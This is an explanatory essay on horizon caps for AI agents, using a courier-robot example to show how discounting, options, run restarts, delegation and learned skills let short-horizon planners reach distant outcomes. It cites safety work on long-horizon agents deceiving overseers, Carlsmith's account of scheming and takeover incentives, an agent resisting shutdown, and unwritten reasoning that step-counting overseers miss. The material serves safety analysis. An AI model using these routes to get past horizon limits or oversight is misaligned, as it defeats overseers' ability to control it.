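# How short-horizon planners can reach long-range outcomes through temporal abstraction, memory and delegation

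## What a planning horizon is and what a cap on it limits

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Its planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions when it chooses what to do. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog that runs when its owner calls, for a reward seconds away. The dog plausibly does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work now to earn a holiday next year. Artificial agents also vary, and some do not look ahead at all. Some look ahead a fixed number of stages, and an agent that looks only one step ahead is called "greedy" or "myopic". Others plan as many steps as it takes to reach a goal, or plan on going on for ever.

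The horizon matters for safety because long plans give an agent reasons to stop people from interfering. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in the most capable ones. The paper proposed forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. A milder remedy is to build the agent but limit how far ahead it plans. Any deliberate limit on an agent's planning horizon is a horizon cap.

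An agent can help bring about an outcome far beyond its planning horizon by planning in longer steps, relying on stored estimates of the future, reading notes from an earlier run, handing work to other agents or leaving something running after it stops. Whether a cap prevents any of these depends on what it limits, and people have used "short horizon" to mean at least five different things.

### States, actions and rewards

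Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in terms of a few parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action.

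For example, suppose a courier robot in a corridor is carrying one parcel. Delivering it to a desk three cells to the left earns a reward of 1, and delivering it to a desk forty cells to the right earns 10. The job ends once the parcel is delivered. The state is the robot's current cell, and the actions are to move one cell left, move one cell right or wait. Each action takes one primitive step, the smallest unit of action and time in the model. "Always go left" and "always go right" are both policies, and a person with a map of the corridor would choose the second.

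If the robot has no map, it can learn a world model, an estimate of the transition rule that it can use to predict what its actions would lead to, and then plan inside that model. Chen and colleagues call this the model-based approach. In the model-free approach, the robot learns directly from experience which actions turn out well, without an explicit model of the corridor. A horizon cap shortens an agent's look-ahead, so it applies only to agents that plan. A model-free courier may have learned to turn right without ever simulating a future step.

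What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards over time. Tasks differ in how long that sum runs. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates finite-horizon problems, which last a fixed number of steps, from episodic ones, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state, as the courier's job does. An episode is such a bounded stretch of interaction, after which the rewards are settled and the agent starts afresh. Other tasks never end, and there a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual cure is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. If r₀ is the reward now and rₜ the reward t steps from now, the discounted return is

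r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted return the agent can expect from that state onwards. If no single reward exceeds 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), however long the agent runs.

### How far a discount factor reaches

The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is a rule of thumb for how far ahead a discounting agent looks. Chen and colleagues call it by its common name, the effective horizon, and note that it is proportional to the number of steps it takes for a reward to lose half its value. A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

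*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a more intuitive interpretation. Discounting by γ is like facing, at every step, an independent 1−γ chance of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. The chance of surviving t steps is then γᵗ, the same weight as in the sum above, and the average lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 plans as if it had, on average, ten steps to live.

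For the courier, the near desk is worth 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 and the far desk is worth 0.9⁴⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.148, so the courier goes left.

The word "horizon" can mislead, because the agent still gives weight to rewards beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal rewards at every step, 35 per cent of the total weight falls on rewards ten or more steps away. A large enough reward can also outweigh any discount. At the same discount factor, raising the reward at the far desk from 10 to 50 makes its discounted worth about 0.739, so the courier turns right, towards a desk four times as far away as its effective horizon. A slightly higher discount factor has the same effect without a larger reward. At 0.95, the original near and far rewards are worth about 0.857 and 1.285, and the courier sets off on a forty-step journey with an effective horizon of twenty. With the original rewards, the courier's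 choice switches to the far desk at a discount factor of about 0.94.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the discount factor above which the best policy stays the same in every state the "Blackwell discount factor". In the corridor it is about 0.945, and the cell next to the left-hand desk sets it, since a robot there has the most to give up by turning round. They are mainly interested in deliberately setting the discount factor below this threshold. The policy that is best for the near future is not always best overall, so a short horizon can make an agent do worse. But an agent that has learned its world model from little data also does worse when it trusts the model's long predictions, and this second loss can be larger. They conclude that a shorter horizon might help, especially where the agent observes only part of its surroundings,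 and they note that real-world applications with little data often use fully myopic agents already. So a cap need not always make an agent worse at its job, and engineers have reasons unrelated to safety for shortening horizons.

### Planning a few steps ahead, for ever

The other common way to shorten an agent's view is to stop planning at a fixed number of steps, N. The agent works out the best course over the next N steps, takes the first action, observes where it has ended up and plans the next N steps from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. *TD-MPC2* (2023), a paper on planning with learned world models, notes that the result is optimal only locally in time and is unlikely to maximise long-run reward.

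Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) turns this drawback into a safety feature. Its designs separate the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, which is a model. The agent's software builds a new planning world at every time step, starting from the current state and using what the agent has learned about how states follow one another. The software computes the policy that would collect the most reward in the planning world, and the agent performs that policy's first action in the learning world. An ordinary planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can, but Holtman's short time horizon agent uses one that is deliberately inaccurate. This planning world stops after N time steps, while the agent goes on acting without end.

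Suppose the courier robot is such an agent, with N set to five, and prefers the sooner delivery when two totals are equal. A plan that goes left earns 1 at the third step. A plan that goes right covers five empty cells and earns nothing. The robot therefore goes left, and would do so even if the reward at the far desk were a million. Any N from 3 to 39 gives the same result, but at 40 the robot goes right. In the five-step case, the cap works as its designer would hope, because the far desk has no influence on what the robot does.

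Holtman gives three reasons to think such an agent is safer. First, it will never start a long-term plan to develop new capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps, which makes it easier for overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad results. Second, its reward function is easier to get right, because errors in how it values events that can happen only in the far future don't immediately affect safety. Third, people could exploit the agent's short planning horizon in an all-out fight against it.

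The first reason depends on the word "only", because the agent can still make an investment that yields reward within N steps even if its benefits continue for years. For example, a courier that props open a fire door to save itself two steps today also changes the building for everyone who comes later. The second reason holds as long as the reward function scores what happens inside the planning world and does not include a forecast of what happens after it. The third reason relies on a weakness that the right people can exploit, but the wrong people and other machines can exploit it too.

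### Five limits under one name

Holtman's N limits what the planner considers, but similar-sounding proposals limit something else. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) include a "limited planning horizon" among the possible mitigations in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it hopes to avoid severe harm from advanced AI. They class it as a safer design pattern, a measure that helps the main defences but is not enough alone. They describe training the agent so that no update depends on outcomes beyond a set time. An agent trained this way has no incentive to develop elaborate plans for exploiting flaws in its task specification, and it can still perform as well over short spans. However, they warn that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all, which would rule out many of the uses people want. Most methods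 of this kind had not been tested in frontier systems when they wrote, but they point to one exception, a version in which an overseer also rewards steps that look sensible.

So the DeepMind proposal constrains the training signal, while Holtman's constrains the trained agent's search, and either constraint can be present without the other. The table applies the five relevant limits to the courier.

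| Cap | What it limits | The courier under this cap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision cap | The number of successive choices the planner looks ahead | Compares plans of at most five choices |
| Clock cap | The amount of world time, in primitive steps, the planner looks ahead | Ignores whatever lies more than five primitive steps ahead |
| Objective cap | The outcomes that count towards the agent's goal: only those up to a set time or the end of the episode | Gains nothing from a delivery after the end of its shift |
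| Training cap | The rewards that training credits to an action: only those that arrive within a set number of steps | Learns from a move only what it earned in the next five steps |
| Run cap | How long one process may act before something stops it or it loses its working context | Halts after five moves, with its working memory wiped |

Every choice in the corridor so far takes one primitive step, so a decision cap of five and a clock cap of five are the same. Holtman's agent also counts in time steps, with one action in each. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) lists bounded-horizon planning beside physical confinement as a containment strategy, and describes it as limiting optimisation to k future steps, with the drawback of "strategic blindness to long-term consequences". The two caps differ once the robot has a command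 such as "drive to the right-hand desk", which is a single choice but takes forty steps. A planner limited to five choices can consider this command, but one limited to five steps of world time cannot plan as far as the reward.

An objective cap limits which outcomes count toward the agent's objective, without changing how far ahead it looks. If the courier has a shift of thirty steps and a planner that looks a hundred steps ahead, it can predict reaching the far desk, but the arrival comes too late to count, so the robot goes left. With a shift of fifty steps, it goes right. Adding a clock cap of five, which limits its look-ahead to five steps, makes it go left again, even though the far delivery would count in full. The five-step look-ahead moves forward with the robot, whereas the end of the shift is fixed and gets closer with each move.

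Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates how an objective cap could remove a model's incentive to seek power. Carlsmith considers a model that cares only about the reward it gets within the current episode. If no AI could seize control of anything for at least six months, and the episode is shorter than that, such a model has no incentive to work towards a takeover or to help other AIs with one. It would have an incentive to report other AIs' plans to people if doing so earned it more reward. The incentive to seek power can return if the model cares about anything that happens after the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the number recording its reward never to be edited afterwards. Although this goal seems limited to the episode, it would give the model a reason to gain and hold power to guard that number for as long as the database exists.

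*Scheming AIs* also contains the concept closest to a training cap. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time after an action that training actively punishes a model for not optimising. Training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences beyond that span, but the model might still come out of training with goals that reach past it, and much of *Scheming AIs* is about how likely that is. A training cap also applies only to learning, not to any search added afterwards. Suppose training credits each of the courier robot's moves only with what it earns in the next five steps, so that the robot learns to go left from the starting cell. If an engineer then connects the trained robot to a map and a route planner that searches fifty steps ahead and chooses by total reward, it will go right.

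A run cap, lastly, need not shorten the view at all. Let the courier look fifty steps ahead but halt after every five moves, with its working memory wiped, and let someone restart it where it stands. If its world model leaves the halts out, the first run heads for the far desk and stops at the fifth cell. The second run knows nothing of the first, looks ahead from the fifth cell, finds a reward of 10 thirty-five steps away and drives on. Eight runs make the delivery. None of them needed to remember anything, because the robot's position in the corridor already stored the progress. (If the world model did include the halts and no restart, the far desk would be out of reach and the robot would go left.)

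*IID vs Myopia*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes not remembering the past from not looking ahead. Inside an episode the two coincide, since the episode bounds both. Beyond a single episode, an agent can plan only a short way ahead and still have a long memory, or, more unusually, plan far ahead while remembering little. Policy proposals can blur this distinction as easily as technical ones. Osogami's *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Holtman describes, separately from the short-horizon planner, an interlock that halts the agent after a set number of steps. Both concern something close to a run cap, and either could apply to an agent that plans decades ahead.

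A discount factor is not in the table because it is a soft version of whichever limit it replaces, not a separate limit. In a planner, it gives steps less weight the further away they are, whereas a clock cap would cut off the distant ones entirely. In a learning rule, it gradually reduces distant credit in the same way. The courier with a discount factor of 0.9 and the courier with a five-step look-ahead both go left, but only the courier with the discount factor will change course for a reward of 50.

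### Three ways to a distant outcome

A capped agent can also "bring about" a distant outcome in several senses, and the cap limits some more than others. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test that helps to distinguish them. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intended to get the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

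Any agent can cause side effects in the distant future, however short its planning horizon. If the courier robot goes left a thousand times, it wears a groove in the floor, and next year somebody trips on it. The robot would still go left if the groove were guaranteed by other means, so the groove was never part of its reason for going left. No horizon cap prevents such outcomes, and a tight one may make them more common, because a planner whose horizon ends before next year cannot plan to avoid harm then. Side effects can also be large. Carlsmith allows that humanity could in principle end up disempowered without any individual AI actively optimising for it.

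A distant outcome can also come about because someone else did the long-range planning. Suppose a dispatcher wants a parcel delivered to the far desk by a courier robot that looks only five steps ahead. The dispatcher places a token worth 2 on every fifth cell to the right, and the robot can collect each token once. From the starting cell, the robot now finds 2 to its right and 1 to its left, so it goes right. When it takes the first token, the next is exactly five steps away, and it continues down the corridor from token to token. For the first thirty-five steps, the far desk plays no part in its calculations. If the delivery were guaranteed in advance, the robot would still go after the tokens, but the dispatcher would have had no reason to place them. The long-range plan therefore belongs to the dispatcher, and the parcel travels forty cells even though the robot stays within its clock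 cap at every step.

The third way is for the agent itself to steer towards the outcome. The courier that looks fifty steps ahead takes its first step to the right because of the desk at the end. It would have no reason to drive there rather than wait if the parcel were sure to arrive and earn its reward whatever the robot did. Horizon caps exist to prevent this kind of steering, and an example from Ward and colleagues shows why. A robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends the steps on the way: getting the beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot has a reason to resist for as long as the errand lasts, so a courier bound for the near desk has one for three steps, and a courier bound for the far desk has one for forty.

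The second way can turn into the third even if the courier's movements stay the same. If the courier had laid the tokens itself on an earlier run, when it could plan further ahead, the plan would be its own, even though it looked no more than five cells ahead at any later step.

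## Options and macro-actions: making each planned step longer

The courier robot has so far planned its route one cell at a time, but people seldom plan in such small steps. Someone deciding whether to visit a distant city first considers the whole trip, then chooses between flying and driving, and only much later moves the muscles that lift the phone to call a taxi. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses this example to introduce a way for artificial agents to plan at several time scales at once, called temporal abstraction. A planner that works in trips instead of muscle movements can plan further ahead even when the number of decisions is capped.

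### Macro-actions and options

The simplest long step is a macro-action, a fixed sequence of primitive actions, such as "move right ten times", that the planner treats as a single action. A robot carries out the sequence without checking its surroundings, which engineers call open-loop execution. If a trolley is blocking the sixth cell, the robot still attempts its last five moves and pushes against the trolley each time.

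An option can respond to what happens while it runs. Sutton and colleagues define it by three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The internal policy π chooses the option's primitive actions. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops on reaching each state. In one of their examples, an option for opening a door, the agent may start the option wherever there is a door. The policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open.

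A single action is an option that always stops after one step, and a macro-action is a sequence of these one-step options. The planner can therefore choose from a single set of short and long steps. Options can also select other options, so a long step can contain shorter ones.

The courier robot now has two options, "drive right" and "drive left". It can start either one in any cell, and then moves in that direction until it has crossed ten cells or reached a desk. Whether the option stops therefore depends on how long it has been running as well as on the current cell. Sutton and colleagues call such an option semi-Markov. They allow it because an option whose stopping rule depended only on the current state could never time out.

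### What the planner needs to know about an option

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of it, which predicts where the option will leave the agent and how much reward it will collect on the way. Both parts follow from the discounted return. If an option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the return splits at the moment it stops:

(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁) + γᵏV(s′)

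The bracket holds the rewards that arrive while the option runs. V(s′) is the value of the state where it stops, and it shrinks by k discounts because the agent gets there k steps late. Usually neither k nor s′ is certain, so the model averages over the possibilities. The reward part is the expected value of the bracket:

R(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁]

The transition part has one entry for each state in which the option might stop:

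P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

These entries add up to less than 1, because each possible ending counts for less the later it comes. A drive that is certain to end ten cells away has an entry of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for that cell. With both parts in hand, the best value the agent can get from a state using the options on its menu is

V(s) = maxₒ [R(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

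This is the equation that planners use for single actions, with options in their place. It rests on a theorem by Sutton and colleagues, which states that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. Actions in a semi-Markov process may take varying amounts of time. Describing such a process requires the states, the actions, the expected reward of each action in each state, and the joint probability of the next state and the time taken to reach it. An option's internal policy and stopping rule determine its expected reward and this joint probability. Existing planning methods for semi-Markov processes therefore work for options without modification. In the courier's case, the planner can now plan in jumps of ten cells and ignore the nine cells in between.

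The compact form of the model combines the chance of an ending and the delay before it into one number. An entry of 0.349 could mean certain arrival after ten steps or a 39 per cent chance of arrival after one. A planner that holds only these numbers cannot enforce a clock cap, because it cannot work out how long an option takes. An engineer who wants a clock cap has to keep the durations as a separate part of the model.

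### Reaching a plan in fewer passes

Value iteration is a standard way to solve the equation above. The planner starts with a guess at each state's value, typically zero everywhere except at the goal, and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. With each pass, the reward affects the values of states one decision further away. A planner that starts from zero and stops after five passes has looked five decisions ahead, so stopping early is one way to impose a decision cap.

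Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect of options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, with a one-in-three chance of slipping in a wrong direction, and each room had two options, one leading to each of its hallways. The goal was in a hallway. When the planner used only single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per pass, and most cells still had a value of zero after two passes. When it used the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two passes, and the planner had a complete and optimal policy.

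Hallway options, which take the agent to a hallway, work well when the goal is also in a hallway. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, these options alone could never reach it, so the planner also needed single moves. In the first two planning passes, values spread outwards from the goal cell by cell until they reached a hallway. From the third pass they spread room by room, and by the fourth they were close to correct everywhere.

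Adding options does not change the best achievable plan, provided the single actions remain available. As Ciosek and Silver (2015) explained in *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation*, an option is built from the original actions, so it cannot achieve anything that those actions could not. Their planner first solved a set of subgoals roughly in a simplified version of the task, then used the solutions as extra actions in the full version. On problems that included a sliding puzzle with 181,441 states, it needed far fewer passes and somewhat less computing time, and it still converged to the optimal values. Options therefore only save computation when a planner has unlimited time, but they can change which action it chooses when it has to stop early, for example after five passes.

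Options can also make planning slower. Each one adds an alternative to consider in every state where the agent may start it, and Sutton and colleagues cite work showing that extra options can delay value iteration when the initial value estimates are too optimistic. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied how hard it is to choose options well. They considered options with exactly one starting state and one stopping state, and defined two problems. The first is to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes. The second is to find the set of a given size that minimises the number of passes.

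Both problems are NP-hard, even when each action has only one possible outcome. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Jinnai and colleagues proved NP-hardness using the set-cover problem, which asks whether k of the available subsets can together contain every element of a larger set. They turned the elements and subsets into states on paths to a goal, so that k options let the planner finish in two passes if and only if k subsets cover every element.

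Good approximations are also hard to find. For deterministic tasks, again unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set of options whose size is within a factor smaller than order log n of the minimum, where n is the input size. Jinnai and colleagues gave a method that achieves this order, but it takes more computation than solving the original task, so they recommend it only as a benchmark for faster methods. One faster method, which places options at bottlenecks such as doorways, came close to the optimum in their four-room test.

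The hardness result gives little reason to rely on a decision cap, because it concerns the best possible set of options in the worst case. An agent can get around the cap with a single mediocre option that reaches far enough.

### The courier in ten-cell strides

When the courier robot could plan at most five decisions ahead and choose only single moves, the far desk had no influence on its choice. With "drive right" also available, the robot can reach the desk in four decisions, passing the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth cells on the way. The planner compares a total of 10 with a total of 1, and the robot turns right. It still compares plans of at most five decisions.

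A clock cap of five primitive steps still hides the desk, because the first drive alone takes ten steps, and the robot goes left.

*Planning with temporally-extended actions* (Chatterjee and Khardon, 2025) calls the quantity that separates these two cases the "maximal primitive horizon". It is the number of decisions a planner looks ahead multiplied by the longest duration of any one action. For the courier with a decision cap of five, it has risen from 5 to 50. Lowering the cap to three decisions would reduce it to 30, but adding a single forty-cell option would then raise it to 120.

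The clock cap needs a rule for what the robot does after choosing an option. Suppose a token worth 2 lies on the second cell to the right, and a planner with a clock cap of five picks "drive right" to collect it. If the robot must finish every option it starts, it travels ten cells, twice as far as it looked. With a forty-cell option, it would reach the far desk without having considered it. Sutton and colleagues describe a remedy, though they intended it to improve performance. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the option with the value of switching to another, and interrupts the option if switching is worth more. A robot that does this with a five-step view collects the token, then turns round because the near desk is exactly five cells behind it, just within view.

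### Why a long step is still a long wait

Options alone do not weaken the effect of discounting. *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a choice between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Even if a single option leads straight to each reward, the larger one is discounted more, because an option's model applies the discount factor once for every primitive step. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at the end of a hundred-step option keeps less than a thirty-thousandth of its value.

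For the courier, four drives of ten steps each multiply the far reward by 0.9¹⁰ four times, the same as multiplying it by 0.9 forty times. The far desk is still worth 0.148 and the near one 0.729, so the robot still goes left.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed replacing the single discount factor with three. The first discounts rewards at each step while an option is running. The second discounts everything that comes after the option ends, once for each step the option took. The third applies once per decision, regardless of how long the option lasted. Setting the first two equal and the third to 1 gives the ordinary options framework. If the second is higher than the first, the time an option takes reduces the value of what follows it by less, which Harutyunyan and colleagues call time dilation.

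In the extreme case, the second factor is 1, so only the number of decisions matters. The courier's rewards lie at the cells where its options stop, so each reward is discounted by 0.9 per decision. The far desk is four decisions away and worth 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56, while the near desk is one decision away and worth 0.9.

| How the courier discounts | Near desk | Far desk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
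| Per step, using single moves | 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 | 0.9⁴⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.148 | Left |
| Per step, using ten-step options | 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 | (0.9¹⁰)⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.148 | Left |
| Per decision, using ten-step options | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56 | Right |

The per-decision value no longer depends on distance. If the corridor and the options both became ten times as long, the far desk would still be four decisions away and still be worth 6.56. With per-step discounting, it would be worth about five billionths of a billionth. Harutyunyan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a grid with a reward of 1 at one goal and 2 at the other. As they enlarged the grid, the agent that discounted per step made worse choices, when scored with very little discounting, while the agent that discounted per decision did equally well at every size.

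There was also a statistical reason for the change. An agent usually has to estimate an option's model from a limited number of runs, and options vary in how long they take. For example, a drive might take 5 steps half the time and 15 steps the other half, depending on the traffic in the corridor. At a per-step discount of 0.9, the multiplier at the end is 0.59 after a quick run and 0.21 after a slow one. The true average is about 0.40, but an agent that has seen only two runs may easily estimate either extreme. If the second discount factor is 1, the multiplier is always 1, which removes this source of error.

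Harutyunyan and colleagues proved an upper bound on the total error that has two parts, variance and bias. The variance comes from estimating the model from samples and shrinks as samples accumulate. It grows with the gap between the discounts on the shortest and longest options, and with how much the possible stopping states differ in value. Raising the second factor towards 1 can make the estimates less noisy, especially for options that nearly always end in the same place, whereas a higher discount factor normally makes estimates noisier because more of the uncertain future counts. The bias measures how far the new values depart from those under ordinary discounting. It grows as the second factor moves away from the first and as the per-decision factor drops below 1, although the two effects can partly cancel.

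For the courier's ten-step drive, with the second factor at 1, a per-decision factor of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 removes the bias completely. But it also puts the far desk back at 0.148, and the robot goes left again. Removing the bias removes the longer horizon because the bias is the longer horizon, measured against the agent's original objective.

A developer might adopt per-decision discounting to get steadier estimates from scarce data, and lengthen the agent's horizon as a side effect. But Lefebvre and Durand saw scarce data as a reason to shorten horizons. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agent has more trouble predicting where its options lead or how long they take.

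### Where the foresight in an option comes from

The definition of an option doesn't restrict how its internal policy was obtained. "Drive right" contains no foresight, so the planner has to discover by search that four drives lead to a desk. The hallway options in the four rooms contain a little, since someone worked out the shortest way to each exit. Jinnai and colleagues point out that if any option is allowed, the best one is the optimal policy for the whole task. A planner with this option needs to look only one decision ahead.

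Learning can produce a similar result. Suppose engineers first train the courier with no cap, so that it learns that turning right earns the most reward in the long run, and save the resulting behaviour as an option called "usual route". They then add a planner with a decision cap of one. The option's model includes the reward of 10 at the end of the route, so the planner selects the option and the robot crosses forty cells. The planner doesn't have to work out why turning right is best, because the robot learned this during the earlier training, which the cap didn't limit.

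A clock cap of five steps does better against this option, because the usual route yields no reward within five steps, while the near desk yields 1. If the near desk is closed, however, no plan earns any reward within the cap, so the planner has no grounds for preferring one to another. If it breaks ties in favour of learned behaviour, the robot follows the usual route to the far desk and delivers the parcel. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the planner doesn't intend the delivery, since it would choose the same route if the parcel were certain to be delivered whatever it did.

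Sequence models can learn such behaviour without any reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same broad type as language models to predict an expert agent's next action from the sequence so far. The experts visited coloured locations in a set order. Some moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained neither the experts' goals nor rewards. Even so, in the grid world, a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activations which location the expert was heading for.

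The team then trained a second network to adjust the first one's activations. Each adjustment made the model follow one course of behaviour for many steps, such as going to the blue location. A learned switch determined when to move to the next adjustment, and these switches almost perfectly matched the times when the experts changed destination. The adjustments function as options with a stopping rule, and nobody had to specify them by hand.

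In the last stage, Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on longer sequences of locations in new orders, rewarding it only for completing the whole sequence. When the model explored by varying single actions, roughly one attempt in a million succeeded, and training failed. When it explored by choosing among the learned adjustments, a method they call internal reinforcement learning, it reached a high success rate. None of the alternatives they tested learned the tasks within a million episodes. They caution that the environments were small, controlled and built around subgoals.

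This is a clear case of imported foresight. The first network was trained to predict only one step ahead, but the experts it imitated were already pursuing distant goals. During training, the second network used the whole of each recorded sequence, including steps after the current one, to learn which stretches of behaviour belonged together. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced this component with one restricted to past observations before reinforcement learning began, but the options the original had shaped remained.

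Options that agents learn from reward alone tend to degenerate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, describe two common failures: one option takes over the whole task, or the agent switches options at every step. Their method rewards variety among the options and stores each as a list of numbers instead of a separate network. They applied it to simulated walking robots and to language models, where an option stands for a stretch of reasoning that the model does without writing it down. An overseer who counts steps in a model's written reasoning would miss these unwritten steps.

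In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied planners that generate their own intermediate targets and found that most of them pursue targets they cannot reach. Adding a component that rejects targets it judges infeasible improved several kinds of planner considerably.

### Letting the agent choose how long to act

An agent can lengthen its steps without a library of skills by choosing how long each action lasts. Chatterjee and Khardon's planner searches over both the action and its duration at each decision. By their count, a standard planner with two possible actions and a horizon of 100 steps faces 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. If each action lasts ten steps, there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences over the same horizon, but the plans are less flexible.

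In five versions of a test task, a car had to climb out of hilly terrain and received a substantial reward only at the goal. A standard planner that looked 175 steps ahead solved only the easiest version. A planner that also chose how long each action lasted looked just 12 decisions ahead, and it solved four versions in every run and the other in four of five runs. On the easiest version, it made about 3 decisions per episode, compared with about 109 for the standard planner, so someone supervising the agent through a log of its decisions would have about three entries to inspect. The planner still discounts rewards by primitive steps, so a low discount factor would make it short-sighted even if its actions were long.

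*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to make a similar choice without explicit search. At each decision, the model proposes eight actions and chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before observing the result. Each episode allows a fixed number of decisions, and the model earns no reward for success if it runs out. The tasks were sliding puzzles, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and household and science tasks in text form. Across seven settings, success rates were 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points higher than with the best fixed number of actions, and the model used fewer decisions. In Sokoban, it averaged 30.1 moves per episode on a budget of six decisions, but solved only 35.9 per cent of the puzzles.

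This budget limits how many decisions the model may take, not how far it looks ahead. The result still matters for caps because it shows that training under a tight decision limit can teach a model to fit more actions into each decision. In one group of science tasks, the model carried out all eight actions in 83 per cent of its decisions. Simply asking existing models to choose their own durations worked less reliably. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 57.8 per cent in Sokoban when it chose its own durations, against 43.8 per cent with the best fixed number of actions tested, but it did worse on the shortest science tasks, at 46.3 against 58.2 per cent.

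The drawback of longer steps is that the agent checks its surroundings less often. In one of the Sokoban puzzles, a model that always committed to four moves miscounted its pushes and got a box permanently stuck in a corner. *SAGE* (2026) measured the effect of option length in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Over 75 steps, the robot succeeded 76 per cent of the time with three options of 25 steps each and 86 per cent with five options of 15 steps. A schedule that began with its longest option and ended with its shortest succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the same durations in reverse order. Developers competing on performance therefore have little to gain from ever longer steps, and an unpredictable environment gives them a reason to use shorter ones.

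Even so, a few moderately long steps can cover a whole task. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that an average episode of the same block-pushing task lasts about 125 primitive steps, or 12.5 seconds, and that a learned controller with a 50-step horizon spans about 40 per cent of it. A higher-level planner that used such controllers as its actions could plan an entire average episode even if it were limited to three decisions.

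Longer steps let a planner reach a distant outcome within a cap on decisions, but it still has to find the right sequence of steps, and on longer tasks this search becomes the bottleneck. The planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses learned skills as its actions. In one demonstration, it arranged objects to match a picture after executing 16 skills, two of which corrected earlier placements. Its success rate fell as tasks got longer, even where its predictions were accurate. The search keeps the partial plans that seem closest to the goal, but some necessary moves make no immediate progress or even take the robot further from the goal, so the search may discard the right plan.

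### Which caps longer steps get past

Because a planner can reach further ahead by using longer options, a cap on the number of decisions limits its reach only if something else limits how long each option may run. Together, the two limits amount to a cap on elapsed time.

A cap on how far ahead in time a planner can look still limits a planner that uses options, but only under two conditions that a designer can easily overlook. The planner's model must record how long options take, and the agent must be able to interrupt an option that runs past the horizon the planner used to choose it. Learned options remain a weak point when plans look the same within the cap. A per-step discount factor is a soft version of this time cap and limits planners that use options in the same way. A per-decision discount factor is instead a soft version of a cap on the number of decisions, which a planner can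 get past by using options.

An objective cap also still applies if it is measured in world time. Sutton and colleagues specify that any option still running stops when the episode ends, so a courier on a thirty-step shift still gains nothing from the far desk. But an episode defined as five decisions could last fifty steps.

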